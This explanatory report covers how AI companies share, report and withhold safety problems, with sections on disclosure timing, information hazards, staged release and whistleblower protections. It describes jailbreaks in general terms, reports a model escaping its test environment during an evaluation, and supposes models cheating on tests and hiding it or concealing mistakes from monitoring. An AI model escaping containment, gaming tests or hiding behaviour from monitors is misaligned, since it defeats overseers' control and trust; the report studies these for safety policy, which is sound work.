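# Open discussion of AI safety problems across companies, sectors and countries: norms and protections

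## What open discussion of AI safety problems requires, and why silence is common

Open discussion of AI safety problems means telling people outside one's organisation how an AI system has failed, or nearly failed, and what helped. It is most needed for frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. A few companies develop these models by similar methods, so a fault in one model is often present in others. These companies also compete for customers and staff, and laws can punish them for admitting a fault or discussing it with a rival.

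Suppose testers at one company find that their model will explain how to break into a computer network if they split the request into innocent-looking steps. Practitioners call such a trick for getting around a model's safeguards a jailbreak. The company can fix its own model in a week, but its rivals train their models in much the same way, so the trick probably works on those too. A public post would give attackers the method before other companies had a fix. A private call to a rival needs approval from a lawyer, who will ask what the company gains by it. Telling a government office might lead to an inspection. So the testers fix their own model and say nothing, and the other companies' models remain vulnerable.

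Software security has a routine for reporting flaws, called coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw first tells those who can fix it, then publishes after an agreed time. This only works if the finder knows whom to tell and can tell them safely.

### What there is to discuss, and across which boundaries

Open discussion of AI safety problems most obviously covers failures, in which a system did harm or did something its developer had tried to prevent. It also covers near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not), evaluations (structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves), the safeguards developers put around a model, and working practices such as how a company decides that a model is ready for release. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that companies that tell each other about incidents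 and near misses avoid repeating mistakes, and that exchanging test metrics and safety methods prevents duplicate work and raises the minimum standard across the industry.

Near misses are the easiest of these to leave unrecorded. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports, covers tangible harms from systems already in use and does not track near misses, vulnerabilities or anticipated risks. It would not include the jailbreak in the example above, which the testers caught before anyone abused it.

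None of this requires a company to explain how it builds its models. Under the scheme Kolt and colleagues propose, an incident report to other developers would describe the hazardous use and leave out the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. They admit that safety information and commercially sensitive information can overlap. For example, a new technique for making a model follow its developer's intentions is a safeguard that also improves the product.

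Open discussion of AI safety problems has to cross boundaries between institutions, industries and countries. Rivalry and confidentiality hinder discussion between companies, and between a company and a university or an AI safety institute (a government body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks, whatever its current official name). Between industries, the trouble is more often that people do not know each other or share a vocabulary. A hospital that sees a model give dangerous advice may have no contact at the company that trained it, and may not recognise the fault as one that a bank has already met. Between countries, export controls and official secrecy add to these obstacles, and no common authority can settle a dispute over who may know what.

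### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a non-profit funded by leading AI companies, and it runs an information-sharing agreement among them. In its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, the FMF objects to the common practice of talking about information sharing and incident reporting as one activity, and separates three activities.

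| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Several directions | One way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning together and preventing harm | Letting authorities see and oversee safety problems | Containing the damage and repairing it |
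| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The developer's own teams and the affected parties |

Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange of safety knowledge, while incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority that a defined kind of event has happened. If the testers in the example warn their rivals about the jailbreak, they are sharing information. If a criminal uses the jailbreak to shut down a hospital's network, the law may require the company to file an incident report. The engineers who cut off the criminal's account that night are doing incident response, and they cannot wait for information sharing or incident reporting.

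The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) worries that a badly drawn reporting duty can ruin voluntary sharing. If a company's remark in a sharing forum can trigger a legal duty to report, the company will say less there. The FMF's brief therefore assigns near misses and early warning signs mainly to voluntary channels and calls for narrow, precise definitions of what a company must report. The argument is reasonable, but it is also convenient for the FMF's members, who would have to do the reporting. The FMF itself takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, according to its slides for a US government workshop in the same month. In Kolt and colleagues' framework, governments receive reports of near misses as well as actual harms, because officials who hear only of completed disasters learn too late to prevent the next one. The main question is whether companies would still record and pass on near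 misses if they knew that a regulator would read them. AI has very little experience with that question compared with aviation, which has decades of it.

### Why people stay silent

Companies most readily cite trade secrets as their reason for silence. A competitor can learn from an incident log what a new model is able to do and where its developer is struggling. Reputation is a close second, because the firm that reports the most faults can look like the firm that has the most. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, which relays a Financial Times report, researchers said that DeepMind had held back work that made its own models look weaker, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers on other companies' vulnerabilities because it did not want to appear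 hostile. DeepMind replied that it still shares a lot of research with academics. The accounts come from anonymous and former staff, and DeepMind may have told rivals privately about flaws it did not publish. Even so, the case resembles the invented one above.

Secrecy can hurt the company too. Fortune (2026) reports data from the research firm Zeki showing that DeepMind now gains about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who leaves, down from roughly 12. Zeki's researchers think tighter publication rules may have contributed, though the evidence is only that the two changes coincided. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that companies have not yet reached the Pareto frontier between openness and commercial interest, the point beyond which more of one means less of the other, so they could disclose more today without giving up valuable secrets.

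Liability is a less visible reason for silence. Once a company has written down that it knew of a flaw, a court may later read the document. Kolt and colleagues note that a legal duty to disclose test results may perversely lead some developers to test less thoroughly, since they cannot disclose what they have not found. One remedy is a safe harbour, a promise or law that conduct within stated limits will not be punished. De-identification, the removal of details that would reveal who made a report or which organisation it concerns, mainly protects reputations. Both can be part of protected reporting, which is reporting under rules that shield the reporter from punishment, exposure or liability.

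The person who finds a safety problem is usually an employee, and employment contracts commonly forbid staff to discuss internal matters with outsiders. A whistleblower, someone who reports wrongdoing or danger inside or outside the organisation, takes a personal risk that the company's own protections may not cover. Companies can be constrained too. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that a firm may lack the authority to publish what it has shared with a government or another firm. There is also a social obstacle. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, came with the explanation that people found such concerns hard to voice and that signatures would show them how many others shared the worry.

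Competition law also gives companies reason to hesitate, because regulators watch rivals who meet in private. Felstead argues that the mere possibility of an antitrust case can deter lawful safety work.

Companies may also stay silent because of the state. National security rules may forbid a company to share a finding with foreigners, and a company may fear that disclosing a problem will lead to regulation. Both issues arose in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in the AI company Anthropic, used a series of prompts to get Anthropic's new model Fable 5 to give out restricted information about cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior US officials on a Thursday, according to the media reports that Nolan (2026) summarises. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that on Friday there were hours of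 talks, then a telephone call that, according to an Anthropic source, gave the company 90 minutes to take its models down, and then a letter imposing export controls. The order covered all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company switched Fable 5 off for everyone by about ten that night. In the statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

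Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said that the technique could also affect other major models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as Sherwood News reports. If so, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI all had an interest in the details. All three belong to the FMF, whose agreement covers jailbreaks, yet the warning that likely triggered the US controls went to the White House. This supports only limited conclusions. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* notes that Amazon may have been answering a government request, and that officials reportedly also suspected a group linked to China of using the same method, a suspicion that Anthropic disputed. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, but a safety manager at any AI company could reasonably conclude that a developer can lose its product within two days of officials hearing about a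 flaw in a leading model.

Some silence is justified. An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information. For example, a full account of a working jailbreak also shows readers how to carry it out. Kolt and colleagues warn that malicious outsiders could intercept such reports and that the intended recipients could misuse them. People who share safety problems therefore have to withhold some details from some people. The other causes of silence matter because they keep those details from people who could use them to prevent harm.

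### From a shared ideal to a collective action problem

AI researchers endorsed openness about safety early. The Future of Life Institute's 23 *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which grew out of a conference in California, call for "a culture of cooperation, trust, and transparency" among AI researchers and developers. Another principle is that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards.

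For *Safe Artificial Intelligence May Start with Collaboration*, Conn (2017) interviewed researchers and ethicists about the research culture principle. All of them agreed with it, but many wondered how anyone would carry it out. Susan Craw, a computing professor, thought it would suit universities better than companies. The philosopher Susan Schneider expected some governments to ignore it. Joshua Greene of Harvard conceded that the principles had no legal force but thought they were useful for getting people to commit before anyone had a strong incentive to do otherwise. Shahar Avin, who studies catastrophic risks, praised the commercial laboratories for publishing openly and thought this was becoming a norm. Later reports about DeepMind suggest that the norm weakened once there was a strong incentive to break it.

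*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI, explains why good intentions might not be enough. It describes responsible development as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each party believes it does better by not cooperating. A company that spends less on safety moves faster and improves its place in the race. Its rivals then cut their own safety spending to keep up, and the companies end up in roughly the same places as before, with more dangerous products. The paper suggests that older industries avoid this largely because regulation, lawsuits and customers make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. It also acknowledges that its argument assumes being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Where it doesn't, companies are under less pressure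 to cut safety spending.

Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make a company more likely to cooperate: it trusts that others will cooperate, gains a lot if everyone does, loses little if it cooperates and the others do not, gains little by exploiting the others' cooperation, and expects a bad result if everyone defects. Companies can agree on a level of care and still compete on everything else.

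Later pledges did little to change these conditions. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed voluntary commitments to the White House, including a promise to share information about risks with other companies and with governments. Wang and colleagues found that nobody had set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept these commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives only half marks to one developer's promise to inform peers and governments, because the promise uses phrases such as "may" and "aim to". In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew an earlier commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. The justification in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) starts with what happens when one developer pauses, the danger of cooperating alone that Askell and colleagues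 had described.

### A worked example

A small calculation makes the incentives easier to see. The numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration.

In a simple example, five firms each make one safety finding per round, say every three months. Sharing a finding costs a firm c = 3, which covers legal review, staff time and the risk of embarrassment or a lawsuit. The finding is worth b = 2 to each of the other four firms. If everyone shares, each firm receives B = 4 × 2 = 8, pays 3 and ends the round with 5. If nobody shares, each ends with 0.

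In a single round, a firm does better by staying silent, whatever the others do. If the other four share, it gets 8 by staying silent and 5 by sharing. If the others are silent, it gets 0 by staying silent and −3 by sharing. The difference is 3 in every case, so trust alone does not remove the incentive to stay silent.

Sharing can become the better choice if the firms meet repeatedly and permanently exclude any firm that stays silent. This depends on how much a firm values later rounds. Its discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of one unit of benefit in the next round. A firm that always shares earns 5 + 5δ + 5δ² + …, which equals 5/(1 − δ). A firm that stays silent earns 8 once and then nothing. Sharing is at least as good when 5/(1 − δ) ≥ 8, which means δ must be at least 3/8, or 0.375. In general, the threshold is c/B. Most firms that plan a year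 ahead would meet this threshold.

It assumes, however, that the others notice silence immediately. In practice, a firm that reports nothing may have found nothing. Suppose the others detect a silent firm with probability p = 0.25 in each round. The silent firm now collects 8 every round until they catch it, which is worth 8/[1 − δ(1 − p)] on average. The threshold becomes c/[B − (B − c)(1 − p)], or 3/4.25, about 0.71. Firms that expect the market to look entirely different in a year may well have a δ below that. If legal protection and simpler procedures cut the cost of sharing from 3 to 1 and detection does not improve, the threshold drops to 1/2.75, about 0.36, which fully offsets the effect of poor detection in this example.

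The two can also work against each other, because anonymity reduces the loss from sharing but makes it harder to see who never contributes. If it reduces the loss to 1 but lowers the chance of detection to 0.05, the threshold rises to about 0.74, slightly worse than with no protection. One solution is to let a trusted party know the names. Kolt and colleagues suggest de-identified reports for other developers and identified ones for government bodies that can keep them secure. They also propose that only developers who contribute should receive anything, which is similar to the exclusion in the example.

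The model leaves out a good deal, including differences in the firms' positions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), as its title indicates, links unsafe choices to a player's position in the race. In each round of that experiment, two players earn 2 each if both choose the unsafe option and only 1 each if both choose the safe one. Joint unsafe play can be worse only because it risks losing everything accumulated over the race. The totals are 59 for two safe players and 68 × (1 − the maximum risk) for two unsafe ones, so playing safe together is better only if the maximum risk exceeds about 13%. Companies that do not believe the risk is that large may therefore have no dilemma to solve, in which case repeated meetings will not persuade them to share.

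Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a single round than a long series of rounds. A firm that expects the race to end soon has a low δ. They add that real cooperation comes in degrees, that a company may neglect safety without having decided to, and that outsiders can misread what it does. Under permanent exclusion, a firm wrongly accused of silence could never rejoin.

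Excluding a company as a penalty also puts its users at risk, because the company no longer receives warnings. The benefit b leaves out this harm, since it counts only what a finding is worth to firms and not to the public, which has the most to lose from an unrepaired flaw. Exclusion also weakens the group. With four firms left, each receives only 6 per round, and the threshold under perfect detection rises from 0.375 to 0.5. An outside authority can impose other penalties. Askell and colleagues compare two schemes of industry self-regulation in the United States, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, and Askell and colleagues think this may be because a government regulator backs it and can punish firms that fall short.

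## Deciding what to share, with whom and when

Suppose the company's lawyers let the testers from the earlier example talk about their jailbreak. The testers then have to decide who should hear about it, how much to tell them and when. They can work through five questions in order:

1. Who could act on the finding? This includes people who can repair the flaw and people who can protect themselves in the meantime. For the jailbreak, these are the developers of similar models and the businesses that build products on them.
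2. Who could misuse it? A method that anyone can type into a chat window is more dangerous than one that needs a large computing cluster.
3. Will others soon find it anyway? If attackers will probably discover the flaw within weeks, secrecy gains little and defenders need to hear quickly.
4. How long does a fix take? The repair time sets the normal length of the delay. If no full repair is in sight, the testers set a date on which to decide again.
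5. Would a less detailed version serve the purpose? A rival may need the working prompts to test its own model, while a customer may only need to know which feature to switch off.

The answers determine who should receive the finding, how much detail they should get and how long to wait before sharing it. The detail and timing can differ between recipients, so one finding often leads to two or three versions. The testers should also write down their reasons and ask someone who is not responsible for the product's reputation to check them, because it is easy to mistake fear of embarrassment for concern about misuse.

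The chance of rediscovery matters more when the repair is slow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers have a 5% chance each month of finding the flaw themselves. The chance that they find it during a two-month repair is 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. During a year-long repair, it is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. When a repair will take that long, the company should tell users early how to limit the damage, without explaining how to exploit the flaw, so that they have some protection if attackers find it.

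### How true information causes harm

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom catalogued ways that true information can hurt people, three of which matter most here. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which a capable reader can develop without the details. Sometimes showing that something is possible is enough, as with the first nuclear bomb. An attention hazard comes from pointing out something already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many options to search through, and a warning about the most potent one shortens the search.

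A working jailbreak prompt is a data hazard. The observation that a model's safeguards fail when users split up a request is an idea hazard, and a press release about a model's surprising ability to carry out one kind of attack is an attention hazard. Leaving out details therefore works well against data hazards but may do little against idea and attention hazards.

Bostrom's catalogue of information hazards also includes harm to competitors, owners of intellectual property and people the truth would embarrass. A company that calls a finding an information hazard should therefore explain who would be harmed. Harm to the public, rather than to the company's image, is a reason to keep a method from attackers.

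Hiding information can also backfire. An adversary who notices the effort may conclude that the secret is valuable, and Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. He thinks it is often best to ignore an information hazard, because the benefits of information are so large. In other cases the danger comes from people knowing only part of the truth, and the remedy is to tell them more. He does not try to estimate how common or serious the various harms are, so the testers can use his catalogue to notice a risk but not to judge whether it outweighs the value of a warning.

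### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether publishing research increases or reduces the harm from misuse. Publication helps attackers more if they would not have obtained the knowledge anyway and can understand and apply it. Those who gain most are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone. That range depends on what researchers publish. A new scientific insight mostly helps highly skilled readers, computer code helps less skilled ones, and a trained model helps people who could not have afforded to train it.

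How much publishing a problem helps defenders depends on whether they already knew of it, how many more people will then work on it, whether a good solution exists and how hard that solution is to spread. A fix that a company can make on its own servers reaches everyone at once, but one that needs action from millions of people may never reach most of them.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common argument that researchers can publish because another group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasons this way, all of them publish and nobody takes responsibility. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This advice is consistent with the third question in the procedure above, which concerns attackers who find a flaw for themselves. But a company following it would have to hold back even when it expects a rival to publish next month,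 so restraint faces the same collective action problem as sharing.

Software flaws are well suited to disclosure because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and there was no simple remedy short of replacing the master-key system. Disclosure helps defenders even less in nuclear engineering, since knowing how to design a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

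Shevlane and Dafoe argue that misuse of AI research is harder to defend against than software flaws because it often exploits social habits. Criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone, and no software patch can stop people from recognising each other by voice. Detection tools help only partly, because attackers can train their systems to evade them. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases.

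Like society's weaknesses, a model's can be hard to fix completely. A jailbreak exploits behaviour that the model learned in training, so there is no single faulty line of code to correct. The developer can train the model to refuse known versions and add filters around it, but usually cannot prove that no other wording will work. Coordinated disclosure normally waits for a fix, but a jailbreak may never be completely fixed. A more practical rule is to publish once the defences are good enough for the harm at stake, or once further waiting has stopped improving them.

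Unlike locksmiths, developers can update a model on their own servers for every user at once, but they can't do this for copies that people have downloaded. Even a good fix can spread slowly among the businesses that use AI. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists distribution, integration, cost and lack of organisational capacity as barriers.

### Levels of release and the Traffic Light Protocol

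A company rarely has to choose between publishing everything about a finding and saying nothing. It can tell only the affected party, only a government body, a restricted group or the public. Cybersecurity teams use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of colour labels, to show recipients how far they may pass information on. Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates* traces the system to 1999 and the National Infrastructure Security Co-ordination Center. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an association of such teams, took over standardising it in 2015.

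FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* sets out the current version, which has four labels. RED information is for the individual recipients only, such as the people in a meeting. AMBER information may go to those who need it inside the recipient's organisation and among its clients, while a stricter variant, AMBER+STRICT, keeps it inside the organisation. GREEN information may circulate within a community but not through public channels, and CLEAR information may go anywhere. A recipient who wants to share more widely has to ask the sender.

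| Level of release | Nearest label | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Affected party only | RED or AMBER+STRICT | An unrepaired flaw in one company's model |
| Government only | AMBER+STRICT | A result that bears on public security |
| Restricted group | AMBER+STRICT, AMBER or GREEN | A flaw that several developers' models may have |
| Public | CLEAR | A repaired flaw, a general lesson or a method |

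An AI group that adopts these labels needs its own definitions of "community" and "clients". FIRST takes "community" to mean the cybersecurity community unless the sender defines it otherwise, which is far too broad for sharing a jailbreak, and "clients" to mean those who receive cybersecurity services from the recipient. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) says that listeners should treat spoken information as CLEAR if the speaker gives no label. A government agency may pass AMBER information on to other public bodies that need it, so a company that wants its report to stay within one agency should choose AMBER+STRICT.

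The strict label still allows recipients to use what they learn. CISA notes that an organisation may use AMBER+STRICT information to protect outsiders as long as it does not share the information itself. A developer could receive a report of a jailbreak from a rival and block the jailbreak for all its customers without showing them the report.

TLP has no legal force and does not override freedom of information laws, so a company that writes to a public body needs to know which of those laws apply. The labels also do not hide who supplied the information. To keep that confidential, people at a meeting can also adopt the Chatham House Rule, which lets them use what they hear but not reveal who said it or who was there.

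Delayed publication applies these levels in stages. The affected developers might receive a full report today, business customers a warning next week and the public an account in three months. TLP labels do not expire, so a temporary restriction can easily become permanent. The sender may add further conditions to a label and should include the date of the next release.

### Staged release since GPT-2

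The best-known experiment with delay in AI involved a whole model, OpenAI's GPT-2, which wrote coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only the smallest version. The company feared people would use the larger ones to generate fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse on social media, according to its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). It released a version with 355 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) in May, and later ones with 774 million and 1.5 billion. The four stages took nine months, during which OpenAI and outside partners studied possible harms. OpenAI found "minimal evidence of misuse" and cited this as one reason for releasing the two largest versions.

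Critics thought OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model was pointless. Shevlane and Dafoe report that two master's students at Brown University rebuilt and published a version of GPT-2 to show that a malicious group could do the same. One of the students objected that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first argued that such models were not dangerous, and later that their danger was a reason for openness. The lack of misuse does not show whether the delay helped, because there was no comparison case in which OpenAI released everything at once. Staging may have given people time to prepare, or the model may never have been much of a threat.

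Later developers had trouble keeping to a staged release. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on company servers. Someone leaked the model 12 days later, before the company had released it, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The paper also notes that there is no standard period for a staged release and that serious study of social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

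*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. Outside auditors would then have less reason to fear that the developer would shut them out for reporting unflattering results. The proposal addresses a weakness of OpenAI's approach, in which the company chose its own partners.

Since GPT-2's staged release, much of the delay has moved inside the companies. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further changes before it released GPT-4. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that, of the 20 interview participants who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models capable of doing AI research, half expected companies to keep such models internal and only 20% expected public release. One participant called internal use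 a big risk factor because outsiders would have less information. GPT-2's staged release gave outsiders a series of models to examine, but during a long internal period they can examine a model only if the company invites them in.

### What frontier companies publish and withhold

For about a decade, large technology companies attracted academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reports that after ChatGPT's release, leading AI companies began asking employees to keep advances secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers.

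Disclosure about the models has declined too. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much AI developers reveal, and scores generally fell in its 2025 edition (Stanford University, 2025). Among the six companies scored every year, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 and now rank last and second to last. Meta published no technical report for its flagship Llama 4 model. Google released its documents for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

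Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) states that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration of several of their largest systems. Withholding these details matters less for safety than publishing no technical report, because technical reports often contain safety test results.

Companies publish safety material mainly in model cards and system cards, which describe a model's intended uses, limits and tests. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that adoption is uneven and that most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic went further and ran their internal evaluations on each other's public models, which Felstead presents as an example of how frontier companies can work together.

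Counts of research papers give a more mixed picture. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers January 2020 to March 2025 and divides the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. By this count, safety and reliability made up a larger share of generative AI papers from AI companies (255 of 1,272, or 20%) than from universities (438 of 3,140, or 14%). But the companies' safety work was mostly about alignment and testing, and very little of it dealt with risks after deployment. Leaving Meta aside, Google DeepMind had the largest fall in generative AI papers between 2020 and 2024.

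*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024. The share of papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since fallen, although those papers now document their methods better than before. AI safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%) at the conferences covered by *Whose Safety?* (2026).

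The growth in safety papers does not make up for secrecy at the leading companies. *Whose Safety?* finds that this research relies on benchmarks and model internals and rarely uses evidence from people, deployed systems or audits. Companies hold much of that evidence. Paper counts also leave out findings that nobody wrote up, so it is uncertain whether companies withhold a larger share of their safety findings than they did five years ago.

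### The dispute over secrecy

Supporters of restraint can point to the risks of helping attackers and of speeding up AI development. A paper that explains why a model fails at a task may help another company build one that succeeds. Withholding the paper does not remove the risk of faster development, because its authors can still use what they learned. A critic in a *Science* article excerpted by Roughly Daily argues that AI research risks speeding up the development of dangerous models whether companies publish it or keep it secret.

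Supporters of openness reply that outsiders need to repeat a result to check it. If a company says a new safeguard blocks nearly all attacks but withholds the test, other companies may copy a safeguard that does not work. Secrecy also benefits insiders, since access to secrets brings status and power inside an organisation, as Arthur Kantrowitz observed. Bostrom, who cites him, notes that Kantrowitz also believed openness in peacetime increases even military strength. Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge that their framework leaves out the wider benefits of publication, including holding laboratories to account. Those benefits may still make it worth publishing a finding that helps attackers slightly more than defenders.

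Much of this disagreement disappears when a company decides separately whether to disclose that a problem exists and whether to disclose how to exploit it. Security specialists have good reason to worry about attackers, but they do not generally recommend silence. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts to rank priorities for AI security, and trusted systems for sharing information about threats, incidents and lessons came second in importance. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, a conflict of interest they disclose, but the ranking came from the experts they consulted.

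Outsiders can partly infer why a company is keeping a flaw secret from whom it is willing to tell. A company that fears misuse should still be willing to tell a few trusted people who can fix the flaw. If it won't tell anyone, even in confidence, the reason is more likely to be embarrassment, liability or commercial advantage.

### Four findings worked through

The table below applies the five questions to four invented findings. The periods are judgements and can change with the facts of a case.

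| Finding | First audience | What they receive | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safeguard weakness in several models | Affected developers, within days | Enough detail to reproduce and repair it | The type of weakness and the lessons, after repair or a review at 90 days |
| A dangerous-capability result | A competent government body, before release | Test tasks, results and conditions | The overall result and the safeguards, at release |
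| An alignment failure seen in training | Other developers, within two weeks | The training conditions, warning signs and remedies tried | A full paper, within about three months |
| A better test method | Everyone, once the developer has checked it | The procedure, scoring and sample questions | The same, at the same time |

Other developers can act immediately on the safeguard weakness, the testers' jailbreak, but attackers could use it just as quickly, so the full account is shared under AMBER+STRICT. Business customers receive advice on protecting themselves but not the jailbreak method. If the repair is incomplete after 90 days, the developers consider whether more time would improve it. They can publicly describe the type of weakness even if they never publish a working prompt. An outside researcher who finds such a flaw needs a way to report it and legal protection for the research.

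Suppose a dangerous-capability evaluation shows that an unreleased model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Few people outside the company and the government can use the details to reduce the risk, and the test tasks could guide an attacker. Secrecy rules may also limit who can see this information. But the public has an interest in knowing that the model reached a dangerous level and what the company did about it. The company can announce this in broad terms, without naming the most promising route to harm, and review each year whether the withheld details still need protection. If people can already download the model, the company cannot rely on its own safeguards and should also warn those who would have to respond to an attack.

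An alignment failure occurs when a model learns to pursue something its developers did not intend. For example, a model in training might learn to pass its tests by cheating and to hide the cheating. The main defence against such a failure is to change the technology, and attackers usually gain little from knowing about it. Other developers may already be making the same mistake, so they should hear about it before the paper is ready. The company that finds the failure can leave out its commercial training recipe and show the effect in a smaller model that outsiders can study. It should be more careful if a user could trigger the bad behaviour on purpose, because the finding is then also a safeguard weakness.

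A better test method is useful to everyone who evaluates models, and outside criticism will improve it. But the developer should withhold some of the questions, since a model trained on them would score well without behaving any better. The developer can give the hidden set to independent evaluators and publish it once the evaluators have replaced it. The tasks in a test for dangerous capabilities should go only to the people who run it.

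## Protecting employees who raise safety concerns

Now suppose the company's lawyers refuse, and a manager tells the testers to forget the jailbreak and release the model on schedule. If the testers warn anyone outside the company, they may lose their jobs. Most whistleblower laws would not protect them, because the company has probably done nothing illegal.

### Why ordinary whistleblower law fits AI poorly

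A typical whistleblower law protects a worker who reports that an employer has broken the law. An accountant who finds forged invoices can point to a statute that forbids them, but a researcher who finds that a model hides its mistakes from monitoring software usually can't, because few laws govern how a model must behave. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, note that the United States has no single whistleblower law. Federal protections for workers at private companies generally cover specific kinds of wrongdoing, which seldom include the subject of an AI safety warning, and most states protect only reports of legal violations.

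Some American laws set a broader test. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken, and courts have not required the danger to be catastrophic. New York gives workers at private companies similar protection. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a risk of significant harm to one person can be enough under New York's law.

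Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap with an incident from the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body.

Congress passed its main whistleblower laws for finance after disasters: the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the collapse of Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. Sayidali and colleagues want it to act sooner on AI, and argue that lawmakers already have ample evidence of how AI companies suppress reporting. The cases they describe mostly concern OpenAI, so they show how an AI company can silence its staff but not how common this is.

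A clear right to raise safety concerns does little to protect employees who can't prove why they were fired. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and her former colleagues may conclude that speaking up is too risky. The rules on burden of proof therefore matter as much as the rules on which dangers employees may report.

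### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

A 2024 dispute at OpenAI strongly influenced the current rules. OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, a financial stake that vested, or became theirs, over several years. It asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, and those who refused could lose equity that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused, risking nearly $2 million. After the news site Vox reported the terms in May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce them.

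A confidentiality clause protects particular secrets, but a non-disparagement promise also rules out criticism based on public facts. OpenAI's agreement also forbade people who had signed it from mentioning that it existed, so when a former safety researcher made no public complaints, outsiders could not know whether the researcher was satisfied or had signed the agreement.

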